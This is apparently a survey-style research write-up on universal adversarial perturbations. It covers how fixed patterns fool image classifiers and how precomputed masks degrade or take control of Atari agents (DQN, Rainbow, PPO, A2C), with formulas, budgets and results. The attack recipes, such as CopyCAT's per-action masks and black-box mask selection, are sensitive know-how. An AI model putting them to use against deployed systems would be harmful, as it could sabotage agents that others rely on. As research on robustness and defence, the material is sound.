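In 2016, a single perturbation applied to every photograph failed to fool VGG-16 on about 22% of them. Improvements to the algorithm later cut that share to under 2% with the same perturbation budget, so much of the earlier failure rate was due to the algorithm rather than to using one perturbation for every photograph.

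A universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single photograph. In the DeepFool experiments, the perturbation that just changed CaffeNet's label averaged 0.27% of the photograph's length, measured as a vector. The universal perturbation was about fifteen times as long and still failed on one photograph in seven. Random noise would have to be about ten times as long as the universal perturbation to fool the network on most photographs.

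The number of photographs needed is less certain. The 2016 paper reports that a pattern built from only 500, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the 2016 algorithm, they got fooling rates of 15.9% with 500 photographs and 55.0% with 10,000, well short of the original 78.9%. Their own method reached 88.1% with 500, so a few hundred varied inputs are apparently enough for a good optimiser.

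Patterns also work, though less well, on networks they were not computed for. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of photographs, but the one for CaffeNet fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 on only 39.9%. An attacker without access to the network can expect to cause errors, but not to choose which wrong label it gives. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) describes a targeted pattern that made VGG-16 label 82.9% of photographs "sea lion". The same pattern changed the label on 37% to 83% of photographs in four other networks, but it produced "sea lion" only 13.7% of the time on the closely related VGG-19 and almost never on the other three.

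Retraining the network on the patterns, the obvious defence, helped little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten patterns for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, with a pattern added to about half of the photographs. A new pattern computed against the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7% before retraining. The rate was 80.0% after a second round and, according to their poster, 79% after a third. One likely reason is that there are so many patterns to defend against. Shuffling the photographs was enough to make the algorithm produce a different pattern, nearly perpendicular to the previous one (the normalised inner product never exceeded 0.1).

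### Why such patterns exist: shared geometry

The explanation in the 2016 paper starts from the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of photograph x. This perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near x. If the orientations near different photographs were unrelated, no universal perturbation could do much better than random noise. Universal perturbations do far better, so the boundaries near many photographs must have related orientations.

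To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals for many photographs on CaffeNet, scaled them to equal length and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell off quickly, whereas those of random vectors fell slowly, so most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. As a better test, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the 100 leading directions and added it to photographs they had not used to find those directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

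That is good evidence for shared directions, but 38% is well below the 85% the algorithm's own pattern reached. Some of the gap is due to using a random direction rather than a chosen one. The follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), argues that flat boundaries can't account for all of it. If the normals lie in m dimensions, a universal perturbation exists whose length grows with √m, but for deep networks m is too large for this to explain such small patterns. Also, with two equally common classes and one flat boundary, a pattern that pushes one class across the boundary pushes the other further from it, so it can fool at most half the inputs.

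Curvature removes both difficulties. If the boundary curves towards the photograph along some direction, a step in that direction crosses it sooner. The follow-up paper used a small network and only 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, to look for directions in which this happens at many photographs at once. Random vectors from the subspace of those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, about the same rate as the original algorithm achieved with at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, point out that the usual kind of network has boundaries made of flat pieces, so the curvature at any point is zero or undefined. "Curvature" therefore has to mean how the boundary bends over some distance.

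### Or a strong feature that drowns out the picture

Zhang, Benz and colleagues fed VGG-19 a photograph alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, then measured the correlations between the full lists of 1,000 scores. With a targeted universal pattern, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the pattern and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. An untargeted pattern dominated less strongly. With a per-input perturbation, the scores for the sum still resembled the photograph's, although the label had changed. Such a perturbation has its effect only in combination with its own photograph. On this account, a universal pattern is itself a feature that the network responds to, and the photograph acts as noise.

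The plots in the paper are weak evidence for this idea because they use only one photograph and one target class. But if photographs are only background noise, an attacker should also be able to build the pattern from photographs unrelated to the ones under attack. Patterns built from Places365, a collection of scenes, changed VGG-16's label on 92.1% of ImageNet photographs, nearly as many as patterns built from ImageNet itself. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as background, so photographs contribute something that noise does not.

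Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the dominance idea by measuring the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few units dominate. In the early layers, photographs with and without a targeted pattern had similar entropy. In the deep layers, adding the pattern lowered the entropy sharply, to near that of the pattern alone. They then retrained seven networks on inputs made to have low entropy, without using any universal patterns, and the average success rate of targeted patterns fell from 79% to 3%. A defence based on the dominance idea therefore worked, though it was tested against targeted attacks, for which the evidence of dominance was already strongest. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) provides some evidence against the idea, since it found that universal patterns contain a much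 weaker signal than per-input perturbations do.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, attacked a network that reads handwritten digits and then removed seven directions from each perturbation. The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions left it at 25.4%. This shows that few directions matter at any one input, but not whether different inputs share them, because the seven directions were computed separately for each digit. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) comes closer to showing that they do. It found that small subspaces built from one network's gradients on one set of images remained useful against other networks and other image sets, and suggests this is because networks trained on natural images learn similar low-level features.

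If that is right, the two explanations are largely compatible. A feature the network responds to in every photograph is also a direction that changes every photograph's scores in a similar way, and the geometric explanation depends on such directions. None of these tests determines how much of a pattern's effect comes from the curvature.

### From photographs to game screens

The algorithm carries over easily to reinforcement learning agents, the statistics less so. The method needs a network with differentiable scores and a set of recorded inputs, and Tekgul and Marchal later adapted it to Q-values.

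ImageNet photographs are independent, so 500 of them vary widely, whereas 500 successive game states overlap and cover only about half a minute of play, perhaps a single phase of the game. An attacker may therefore need far more states than photographs, or states picked from different moments. But a game keeps the same background, score display and handful of moving objects throughout, so a single pattern has to work on much less varied images. This could well make universal patterns easier to find for a game than for photographs.

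The deeper difference between photographs and game screens is that fooling the network on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A pattern that fools 80% of a large sample should therefore fool about 80% of new photographs from the same source, in any order. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) computes one perturbation for all the frames of a clip. Those frames resemble one another, as game screens do, but fooling the network on one frame still doesn't change the next. In a game it may, so a fooling rate measured on a recorded episode may not hold for the screens the agent sees under attack. The measured rate may be too low if the agent ends up in unfamiliar positions where its margins are small, or too high if the pattern was fitted to situations that no longer arise.

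Untargeted patterns made classifiers give most photographs one of a few "dominant labels", which nobody had chosen in advance. If a pattern has the same effect on an agent, the agent will keep choosing the same action almost regardless of the screen. In Pong, that could hold the paddle against one edge and lose the agent nearly every point. In a game where the repeated action is usually a sensible one, a high fooling rate might lower the agent's score only slightly.

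## Constant masks on DQN and Rainbow: making one action less likely, or another certain

Hussenot and colleagues found in 2019 that a fixed pattern, which they call a mask, can ruin an Atari agent's play, but it needs five to ten times the perturbation budget of an attack computed afresh for each observation. Their simplest mask makes the agent less likely to take whichever action it prefers. They also computed a separate mask for each joystick action, meant to make the agent take that action whatever is on the screen. By switching between these masks, they made DQN agents play almost exactly as a Rainbow agent would.

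### A mask from one recorded episode

The targets were DQN and Rainbow agents trained on four games: Pong, Air Raid, Space Invaders and HERO. There were five agents of each kind, differing only in their random training seed. The games range from Space Invaders, where the background hardly changes, to HERO, a platform game where it changes as the player advances. All the games used sticky actions, meaning the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so episodes differ even when the agent is greedy.

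To compute a mask, the attacker records one episode without interfering. Let o₁, o₂, … be the observations and a₁, a₂, … the actions the agent chose. The mask η should solve

minimise over η: Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, oᵢ + η), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ‖ε𝟏‖,

where π is the softmax of the Q-values at temperature 1 and 𝟏 is a picture in which every pixel equals one. The sum is the log-likelihood of the agent's own choices, so the mask lowers the agent's confidence over the whole episode. Hussenot and colleagues approximate the solution with a single step. If gᵢ is the gradient of −ln π(aᵢ | …) with respect to the newest observation and G is the sum of all the gᵢ, the masks are

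- for an l∞ budget, η = ε · sign(G);
- for an l2 budget, η = 84ε · G/‖G‖₂.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin describe this step a little differently in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a shorter workshop paper on the same experiments. They average the perturbations that a per-observation attack would have produced, then rescale the average to the budget. This gives every observation equal weight because the perturbations are already scaled to one size, whereas summing gradients gives more weight to observations where the agent is undecided, since the gradients are largest there.

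The formula treats the earlier observations as clean. In play they carry the mask too, so from the fourth decision on, the network receives four copies of a pattern fitted only to the newest position in the stack. This could weaken the mask, because the network's first layer has separate weights for each position, and a filter that detects motion by subtracting one observation from the next would not respond to a pattern present in both. Hussenot and colleagues knowingly neglected this effect, and the masks still did enough damage.

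### Five to ten times the budget

The per-observation attack used for comparison also changes only the newest observation, and at each step it accounts for the perturbations already in the earlier ones. Both attackers therefore have the same access to the agent's input, unlike in a comparison with FGSM on the whole state.

In Space Invaders, per-observation attacks cut Rainbow's return by more than half at ε = 0.1, on the 0 to 255 scale, and at ε = 0.2 the agent did no better than random play. A constant l2 mask needed ε = 1, five times as much, to reduce Rainbow to that level. DQN was more robust to the masks and dropped to random play only at about ε = 2, although per-observation attacks had the same effect on it at ε = 0.2.

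The other games gave similar results. For both DQN and Rainbow, a per-observation budget of 0.2 was generally enough to reduce the return to that of random play, while the constant l2 masks needed about 1.5. These factors are rough. According to the workshop paper, its tests covered five episodes for each of the five agents, and each mask came from a single recorded episode.

On photographs, the universal perturbation was about fifteen times as large as the average one fitted to a single photograph. The smaller factor here fits the expectation that it is easier to find one pattern that works on every input when all the inputs come from the same game. But the photograph result is based on changed labels, while this one is based on lost points. For the untargeted masks, Hussenot and colleagues report returns but not fooling rates, so it is unclear how many actions a mask had to change before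 the agent played at random.

Gaussian noise with the same l∞ budget did much less harm than the per-observation attacks. The noise is a weaker control for the l2 masks, because it spreads evenly over the picture, while an l2 mask may have most of its norm in a small area. Moving the same mask to another part of the screen would have been a better test of whether its exact position matters.

### Why l2 masks worked and l∞ masks did not

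Constant l∞ masks with budgets up to about 3 grey levels were ineffective on both agents in Space Invaders. For the other games, Hussenot and colleagues show only l2 masks. How they define the budget probably explains much of the difference.

An l2 budget of ε allows a mask of length 84ε, which the attacker can spread over the whole picture or concentrate on a few pixels. Huang and colleagues apply the same rule to the whole state, which gives a limit of √28,224 · ε = 168ε. The two conventions agree, because four copies of a mask of length 84ε have a combined length of 168ε.

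If the loss is linear in the pixels with gradient g, the best l∞ perturbation raises it by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and the best l2 perturbation raises it by 84ε‖g‖₂. The two gains are equal if g has the same size at every pixel. If g is nonzero at only k pixels and has the same size at each, the l2 gain is 84/√k times as large as the l∞ gain, because the l2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on those pixels. For a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, the l2 gain is 12 times as large.

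The looser l2 limit can't be the whole explanation, because per-observation attacks have the same choice of norms and their l∞ versions work well. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, those l∞ attacks often halved the return with a perturbation of a quarter of a grey level. Averaging over many observations changes the shape of the gradient, and this may matter more.

Suppose, for example, that every pixel has a gradient of +1 or −1 in every observation. The sign never changes on 49 pixels and varies at random on the other 7,007, so the gradient at each of those 7,007 pixels averages close to zero over a long episode.

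| | Gain per observation with an l∞ budget | Gain per observation with an l2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for each observation | 7,056ε | 7,056ε |
| One mask for all observations | 49ε | 588ε |

For a single observation, the norm makes no difference, because the l2 attacker has no reason to favour any pixel and changes each by ε, as the l∞ attacker does. A mask gains only on the 49 pixels where the observations agree. The l∞ mask can change each of these by ε, while the l2 mask can use its whole budget on them and change each by 12ε. To match an l2 mask at ε = 1, the l∞ mask would need a budget of 12 grey levels, four times the largest that Hussenot and colleagues tried.

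Real gradients are not this simple, and Hussenot and colleagues give no figures on how concentrated their untargeted l2 masks were. Their later masks, one for each action, do show such concentration. One of them has an l2 length of 352.6 and changes a pixel by as much as 75 grey levels, yet it is close to zero over most of the picture. A mask of the same length spread evenly would change every pixel by only 4.2 levels.

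The l∞ masks that failed in 2019 were made in essentially one step, with small perturbation limits, and tested in one game. Other l∞ attacks have worked. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues later reduced a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to about −20 with an l∞ pattern of 2.55 grey levels, and the 2020 version of Hussenot and colleagues' attack controls agents in Space Invaders under an l∞ limit of about ten.

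### One mask for each action

An attacker who makes the preferred action less likely doesn't control which action replaces it. For full control, Hussenot and colleagues computed one mask for each action a, by minimising

mean of [−ln π(a | o₁ + u, …, oᵢ₋₁ + u, oᵢ + η)] + α‖η‖₂².

The term −ln π(a | …) is small when the agent is nearly certain to choose a. The penalty α‖η‖₂² keeps the mask small and replaces the fixed budget. The term u is random noise of up to 50 grey levels in either direction, drawn separately for each pixel. The noise prepares the mask for earlier observations that carry other masks, because the attacker can't know in advance which actions it will have just forced.

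The recorded observations came from 25 episodes played by the DQN agent under attack and 25 played by the Rainbow agent it was to imitate. Hussenot and colleagues wanted data from both because an attacked agent that behaves like Rainbow will reach positions that DQN seldom reaches. They ran 1,000 optimisation steps, each on 128 observations, at a temperature of 0.1.

This objective focuses training on the hard observations better than the untargeted one does. It raises the probability of a fixed action, so the gradient is largest where the agent strongly prefers another action and fades once the agent chooses the fixed one. Over many steps, the mask therefore improves mainly on the observations where it still fails. The untargeted objective lowers the agent's confidence in its own choice, and it produces almost no gradient on observations where the agent has a clear preference, which are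 the hardest to change.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, a revised version of the 2019 paper, dropped the untargeted masks and simplified the targeted ones. For each action a, CopyCAT solves

maximise over δₐ: mean of [ln π(a | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, oₜ + δₐ)] − α‖δₐ‖₂², subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε.

The published formula has a plus sign before α, which would reward large masks. It should be a minus, given the term's stated purpose and the 2019 formula. The attacker alternates between taking gradient steps on batches of eight observations and clipping the mask to the budget. The data are 10,000 observations from the agent's undisturbed play. They no longer include episodes played by the target policy, which is the policy the attacker wants the agent to follow, or noise on earlier observations.

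During the game, the attack runs as follows:

1. The target policy, here a trained Rainbow agent, receives the clean observations and picks an action.
2. The attacker looks up the mask for that action and adds it to the newest observation.
3. The DQN agent chooses an action from its stack, which by now contains masks from the last four steps, often for different actions.

CopyCAT lies between a per-input attack and a single constant mask. It has at most 18 masks, each universal and precomputed, and only the choice among them depends on the screen. To make that choice, the attacker has to watch the game and run the target policy on every screen, but it doesn't have to compute gradients through the agent's network each time.

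### How a fixed mask beat a per-frame attack

CopyCAT made DQN take the targeted action in more than 99% of decisions. Hussenot and colleagues compared it with a targeted FGSM attack that aims at the same Rainbow actions but computes a new perturbation for every observation and changes only the newest observation. In Space Invaders, the FGSM attack never exceeded about 75%, and it did not raise DQN's return to Rainbow's in any of the three games tested (Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid). The comparison used equal l2 lengths, taking the longest mask of each set, so CopyCAT's higher success rate was not due to larger changes.

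This is consistent with the bound on universal patterns, which compares the best possible attacks of each kind. FGSM took only one gradient step per screen, while CopyCAT optimised each mask at length before the game.

Taking only a single step particularly limits a targeted attack, because the step may lower the preferred action's Q-value and raise the target's but leave a third action with the highest. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker wants the one with 0.5. A step changes the values by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.4, to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At temperature 1, the target's probability rises from 26.6% to 33.8%, which is what the attacker was trying to achieve, but the agent takes the third action. An attacker who recomputed the gradient after this step would start to push the third action down. A larger single step might not help, because the gradient may be inaccurate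 that far from the clean picture.

The 2019 experiments with per-observation attacks fit this account. FGSM could stop DQN from taking its preferred action but was not precise enough to impose a chosen one. Attacks with several gradient steps could do both, and made more than 95% of DQN's actions match Rainbow's. They needed a smaller budget than the masks when both are measured in the same units. All the figures are for Space Invaders, and dividing an l2 length by 84 gives the equivalent ε.

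| Attack | l2 length in grey levels | Equivalent ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-observation, untargeted, on Rainbow | at most 17 | 0.2 | random play |
| One l2 mask, untargeted, on Rainbow | 84 | 1 | random play |
| Per-observation with several steps, targeted, on DQN | at most 126 | 1.5 | almost Rainbow's score |
| One mask per action (2019), on DQN | 353 (one example) | 4.2 | Rainbow's score |

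To take control, then, the universal version used about three times the length. It may need less, because nobody searched for the shortest masks that would work. A CopyCAT mask for "do nothing" in Space Invaders is only about 199 grey levels long (0.78 on the 0 to 1 scale). An l∞ FGSM perturbation with the same ε of 0.03 would be more than three times as long.

Hussenot and colleagues also attacked untrained DQN networks with random weights. CopyCAT lost its advantage on these networks, as FGSM made them follow Rainbow's policy at least as well. They conclude that an untrained network is easier to fool than a trained one. Their 2019 results seem to contradict this, because in Space Invaders the per-observation attacks needed ε = 5 to raise an untrained network to Rainbow's score, but only about 1.5 to bring a trained DQN agent close to it.

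The two findings may be compatible. A trained DQN agent already agrees with Rainbow on many screens, while an untrained network agrees only by chance, so the attacker has to change more of its actions. The untrained network could therefore need a larger budget even if a single gradient step is more reliable on it. In any case, an untrained network can reach Rainbow's score only because Rainbow chooses its moves. The masks make the network output those moves, and the rest of the screen hardly affects its output.

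This resembles Zhang, Benz and colleagues' explanation for photographs, in which a targeted pattern acts as a strong feature and the picture as background noise. Hussenot and colleagues similarly guess that a mask moves all possible observations into a region where the agent chooses one particular action. They ran the same procedure on the photograph classifier VGG-16, with "tiger shark" as the target label. A mask computed from 80 photographs produced that label on 88% of the other 920.

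A mask fitted to undisturbed play can also keep working in unfamiliar positions. CopyCAT's masks were fitted to DQN's own games, and they still worked while DQN played like Rainbow.

### Why 85% of the right actions did not give the right score

Hussenot and colleagues used the return to judge whether the attack had reproduced Rainbow's overall behaviour and not only its individual actions. They picked games in which Rainbow clearly outscores DQN, so a successful attack had to raise DQN's score. This is a demanding test because almost any disturbance can lower an agent's score, but an accidental improvement is unlikely. The test doesn't prove that the two agents play alike, since different styles of play can earn the same score.

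Some settings met the criterion for actions but not the one for return. In Space Invaders, masks with a budget of 5 (presumably grey levels, about 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale) made 85% of DQN's actions match Rainbow's, but the return never reached Rainbow's. With budgets of at least 0.04 and a very small penalty on length, both the actions and the return matched.

At fifteen decisions a second, an agent that matches on 85% of its decisions makes a wrong one about every half second. At 99%, it makes one about every seven seconds. If errors are independent, the chance of a full second without one is 9% in the first case and 86% in the second. Dodging a shot in Space Invaders may take several correct moves in a row.

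Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that separates the number of errors from their cost. They study programs that learn to copy an expert, but the argument applies equally to an agent that an attacker forces to copy one. Suppose the agent differs from the expert in a share m of its n decisions, and a single wrong action followed by expert play costs at most u. Then

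expert's return − agent's return ≤ u · n · m.

For an episode of 1,000 decisions, a mismatch of 15% allows a loss of up to 150u, and a mismatch of 1% allows up to 10u. The size of u depends on whether the expert could recover from a wrong action. Rainbow can often move a misplaced Pong paddle back in time to hit the ball, but it cannot regain a life lost in Space Invaders.

The bound above holds when m is measured in the positions the agent itself reaches, as Hussenot and colleagues measure it. If m is measured only in positions from the expert's own games, the guarantee weakens to n²m when the loss at each step is at most 1, because one mistake may take the agent to positions where it makes many more. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track. A match rate from a recording would therefore be weaker evidence of control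 than the same rate from a game under attack.

The 85% includes decisions in which DQN would have agreed with Rainbow anyway. Suppose the two agree on 40% of screens without any attack, and the masks don't change those choices. The 15% of mismatches then all fall among the remaining 60%, so the attack fails in a quarter of the cases where it has to change DQN's action. Rainbow is the better player because it chooses differently from DQN in those cases. The failures may also include the most important moments, because a mask is most likely to fail where DQN strongly prefers another action.

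The timing of the errors may also matter. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) derives an upper limit on how far an attacker can push an agent towards a chosen policy. The agent's sensitivity to changed observations affects this limit most early in an episode, when a different action can affect everything that follows.

An attack needs to succeed on far fewer steps to ruin an agent's score than to control the agent. Lin and colleagues' timed attack did as much damage on a quarter of the steps as on all of them. So a fooling rate of 25% may be enough to ruin an agent's score, even though a match rate of 85% may be too low to steer the agent.

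### Masks for an agent whose weights are unknown

The attacks so far require read access to the agent's weights. In a preliminary test on Air Raid, Hussenot and colleagues instead gave the attacker access to four other DQN agents and permission to query the victim. The attacker optimises each mask against mixtures of the four agents' action probabilities, drawing new random mixing weights during the optimisation. A mask that works on every mixture should also work on an agent that resembles them.

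The attacker computes 100 candidate masks for each action this way, from different random starts, and tests them on the victim. In each trial, the attacker takes four consecutive observations, puts randomly chosen masks on the first three and the candidate on the last, and checks whether the victim chooses the intended action. This imitates play, where the earlier observations carry other masks. The candidate with the highest success rate for each action goes into the final set.

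The attack worked, though less well than with access to the weights. The test covered only one game, and the four substitute agents used the same learning algorithm as the victim. Hussenot and colleagues expect targeted masks to transfer less easily in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because agents trained from different seeds may divide the possible screens among their actions very differently.

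Transfer also depends on what the attacker optimises for. *FLARE* (2023) uses universal masks as fingerprints to recognise copies of a trained agent. It searches for masks that fool the original agent but not independently trained agents with the same network design. Two agents can therefore play the same game well and still differ in which masks fool them.

Yamabe and colleagues found another way to attack without the victim's weights. They use recordings of the desired behaviour to train an attacking policy, which learns by trial and error which false observations make the victim behave that way. In the most restricted version, the attacker doesn't see which actions the victim takes. They tested the attack on simulated robots and simple grid worlds instead of Atari games. Their attacker also chooses a new false observation at every step, so it doesn't have the precomputed masks that let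 CopyCAT run with little computation.

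## Perturbations computed beforehand and added in real time: DQN, PPO and A2C in three games

The constant masks on DQN and Rainbow came from long recordings of earlier games. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to manage with far less. Their attacker watches the first k states of an episode, computes one pattern from them and adds it to every later state of the same episode. They hypothesised that successive screens are so alike that a pattern fitted to the opening would go on working. The pattern is

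r = ε · sign[(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇J(sᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the first k states and J is the loss that FGSM uses. In other words, it is FGSM with an averaged gradient. Xiao and colleagues labelled the attack obs-seq-fgsm-wb, which later work shortened to OSFW.

### One pattern from the opening of a game

The Atari results are for a method closely related to OSFW. In the revised version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked DQN agents in Pong and in Enduro, a racing game. The attacker had no access to the agent's weights when computing the universal perturbation, so it estimated the gradient by raising and lowering a pixel's value slightly and observing how the agent's outputs changed. At two queries per pixel, one 84 × 84 picture takes 14,112 queries. The attacker avoided more than half of them by testing random pixels first and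 then the neighbours of those that mattered. It also used only 12 of the first 60 frames, choosing those in which the Q-values varied most between actions.

| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM, new for each state | One pattern, estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −9 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 11 |

The figures are rewards over the first 500 frames of a game, with budgets on the 0 to 1 scale. Estimating the gradient did little by itself to weaken the attack. An attacker who estimated a new gradient for every state, pixel by pixel, still got the agent down to −13 in Pong and 2 in Enduro. Most of the gap between the last two columns therefore comes from using one pattern, but some comes from the attack's late start, which leaves the first 60 frames undisturbed. If points accrue evenly, 60 undisturbed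 frames followed by 440 frames of FGSM would leave the Enduro agent with about 7 points. The late start would then account for roughly half the gap at ε = 0.01 and only a fifth at 0.005.

The same group has published scores for OSFW itself, with exact gradients, only for the driving simulator TORCS. The agent earned 571 without an attack, 5.8 under FGSM at ε = 0.05 and 8.6 under an OSFW pattern computed from ten frames. Under a fixed pattern of random noise, it earned 582. When OSFW used 60 frames instead of ten, the agent earned 22.6, perhaps only because the car drove undisturbed for longer.

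The number of opening frames the attacker needs, k, depends on the game. Xiao and colleagues found that k = 10 was enough for a strong attack in Pong, while in Enduro k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60. These tests used estimated gradients and only the top fifth of the k frames, so the Pong perturbation was computed from two frames. This is less surprising given that Pong's screen hardly changes apart from two paddles and a ball.

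Pan and colleagues pick frames by the spread of their Q-values. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues use a similar filter, though they adapted it from Lin and colleagues' measure of critical states. In TORCS, with estimated gradients and a budget of 0.05, a pattern computed from the 12 frames with the widest spread cut the reward to 30, while one from the 12 with the narrowest spread left it at 303. A pattern from all 60 frames cut it to 27, so choosing frames saved queries but did not make the attack stronger. Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking high-variance states reduces the agent's reward more. The proof assumes that the attack makes the agent lose more where the Q-values vary more, which is most of the conclusion. This assumption can fail, because an attack that only pushes the agent to a second-best action nearly as good as the best reduces the reward little, however bad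 the remaining actions are.

### From a recorded episode to a stored pattern

OSFW has to compute a new pattern in every episode, and how well the pattern works depends on what happened in that episode's opening. Tekgul and colleagues wanted a pattern that the attacker computes once and can use in any later game. They propose two such attacks, UAP-S and UAP-O, both built on the universal-perturbation algorithm for photographs. The attacker works as follows:

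1. Record every state of one episode of normal play, and copy the agent's network.
2. Discard the states in which the agent has no strong preference among its actions.
3. Search for a pattern that changes the copied network's choice in at least 95% of the remaining states.
4. Add the pattern to what the agent sees in all later episodes.

The filter in the second step keeps a state s if

Var_a[softmax(Q(s, a))] ≥ β,

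where the variance runs over the actions a, and β is the average of this variance over all recorded states. Suppose there are three actions. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have a variance of 0.161, and probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% have a variance of 0.002. If the recording held only these two states, β would be 0.081 and the attacker would keep the first. Because the threshold is an average, some states always survive, even when the agent is nearly indifferent throughout.

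The search works as it does for photographs, with Q-values in place of label scores. Where the current pattern r doesn't yet change the agent's action, DeepFool supplies an addition. With m as the action the agent still chooses and l as the action whose decision boundary is nearest, each DeepFool step is

Δr = (|Q(s*, l) − Q(s*, m)| / ‖w‖²) · w, with w = ∇Q(s*, l) − ∇Q(s*, m),

where s* is the state with all changes so far. The steps are longest where the agent's lead is hardest to overturn. For equal gradients, a state with a margin of 2 contributes a step ten times as long as a state with a margin of 0.2. OSFW's averaged gradient works the other way round, since the softmax gives most weight to states in which the agent is undecided. The filter and the search thus both direct the effort at the decisions an averaged gradient tends to neglect.

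After each addition, the attacker cuts the pattern back to the budget. The published algorithm gives this step as sign(min(abs(r + Δr), ε)), which can't be right. The minimum is never negative, so its sign is +1 wherever the pattern is not exactly zero, and the result would brighten nearly every pixel by the full range from black to white. The l∞ limit that the paper states calls for

r ← sign(r + Δr) · min(|r + Δr|, ε),

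which keeps the direction of each change and caps its size. With ε = 0.01, a value of −0.014 becomes −0.01 and a value of 0.004 stays as it is.

For A2C and PPO, the search needs a score for each action. Tekgul and colleagues write that the attacker copies the critic, the part of the network that estimates the value V(s) of a state, and calculates V(s) for each action. This description is incomplete because V(s) doesn't depend on the action. Both agents also have a policy that scores every action, and the search could use those scores.

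### Four patterns or one

UAP-S ("state-agnostic") adds the same 84 × 84 × 4 perturbation to every state, with a different 84 × 84 pattern for each of the four positions in the stack. UAP-O ("observation-agnostic") uses one 84 × 84 pattern for all four positions, so only UAP-O adds the same perturbation to every observation.

To get from one to the other, Tekgul and colleagues take the UAP-S step and average its four parts. If w₁, …, w₄ are the parts of w that belong to the four observations, the UAP-O step for every observation is

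(|Q(s*, l) − Q(s*, m)| / (4‖w‖²)) · (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

This is the shared pattern closest to the UAP-S step, but it usually stops short of the boundary. If the Q-values change linearly with the pixels, the step closes only a share of the gap between the two actions:

‖w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄‖² / (4‖w‖²).

The share is 1 if the four parts are identical, a quarter if they are equally long and perpendicular to one another, and zero if they cancel. A network that detects motion by subtracting one observation from another produces parts that cancel. The attacker can make up for short steps by taking more of them, up to the budget's limit, unless the parts cancel completely.

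The third attack, OSFW(U), does not need DeepFool. The attacker computes an OSFW pattern from the first k states of the recorded episode, without the filter, then stores and reuses it in every later game. Like UAP-S, the pattern has four different parts. The printed loss is −log Q(s, â), where â is the chosen action. This is undefined when the Q-value is negative, as it should be when the agent expects to lose a game of Pong. The formula makes sense if Q stands for the softmax of the Q-values, which Pan and colleagues use to turn DQN's outputs into action probabilities. The loss is then the same as FGSM's.

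### What the patterns did to the scores

Tekgul and colleagues trained a DQN, a PPO and an A2C agent for each of three games, Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In Freeway, the agent earns a point each time it gets a chicken across a busy road. All nine agents used the network design of the 2015 DQN. Tekgul and colleagues averaged returns over ten episodes and tested perturbation budgets up to 0.01 in the l∞ norm. Their comparison included random noise, FGSM on the whole state and the original OSFW.

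Random noise caused no significant drop in return. FGSM was the strongest attack and in some cases eliminated the entire return at a very small budget. UAP-S was second in almost every combination of game and agent, and from ε = 0.004, about one grey level, it reduced every agent's return by more than half. UAP-O was roughly as strong as the two versions of OSFW, and its inventors consider it effective from ε = 0.006. Using one pattern for all states, and then one for all observations, therefore required a somewhat larger budget in these tests. At ε = 0.01, all the attacks destroyed the agents' play, except that of the PPO agent in Freeway.

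"More than half" is an odd measure for Pong, where the return runs from −21 to 21. An agent that falls from 21 to 10 has lost half its return and still wins 21 to 11. The claim of total destruction at 0.01 is easier to interpret, and for DQN there are exact figures, including some for larger budgets:

| Game and ε | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
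| Pong, 0.01 | 21 | −21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong, 0.02 | 21 | −19.9 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −20.0 |
| Pong, 0.05 | 21 | −20.5 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.0 |
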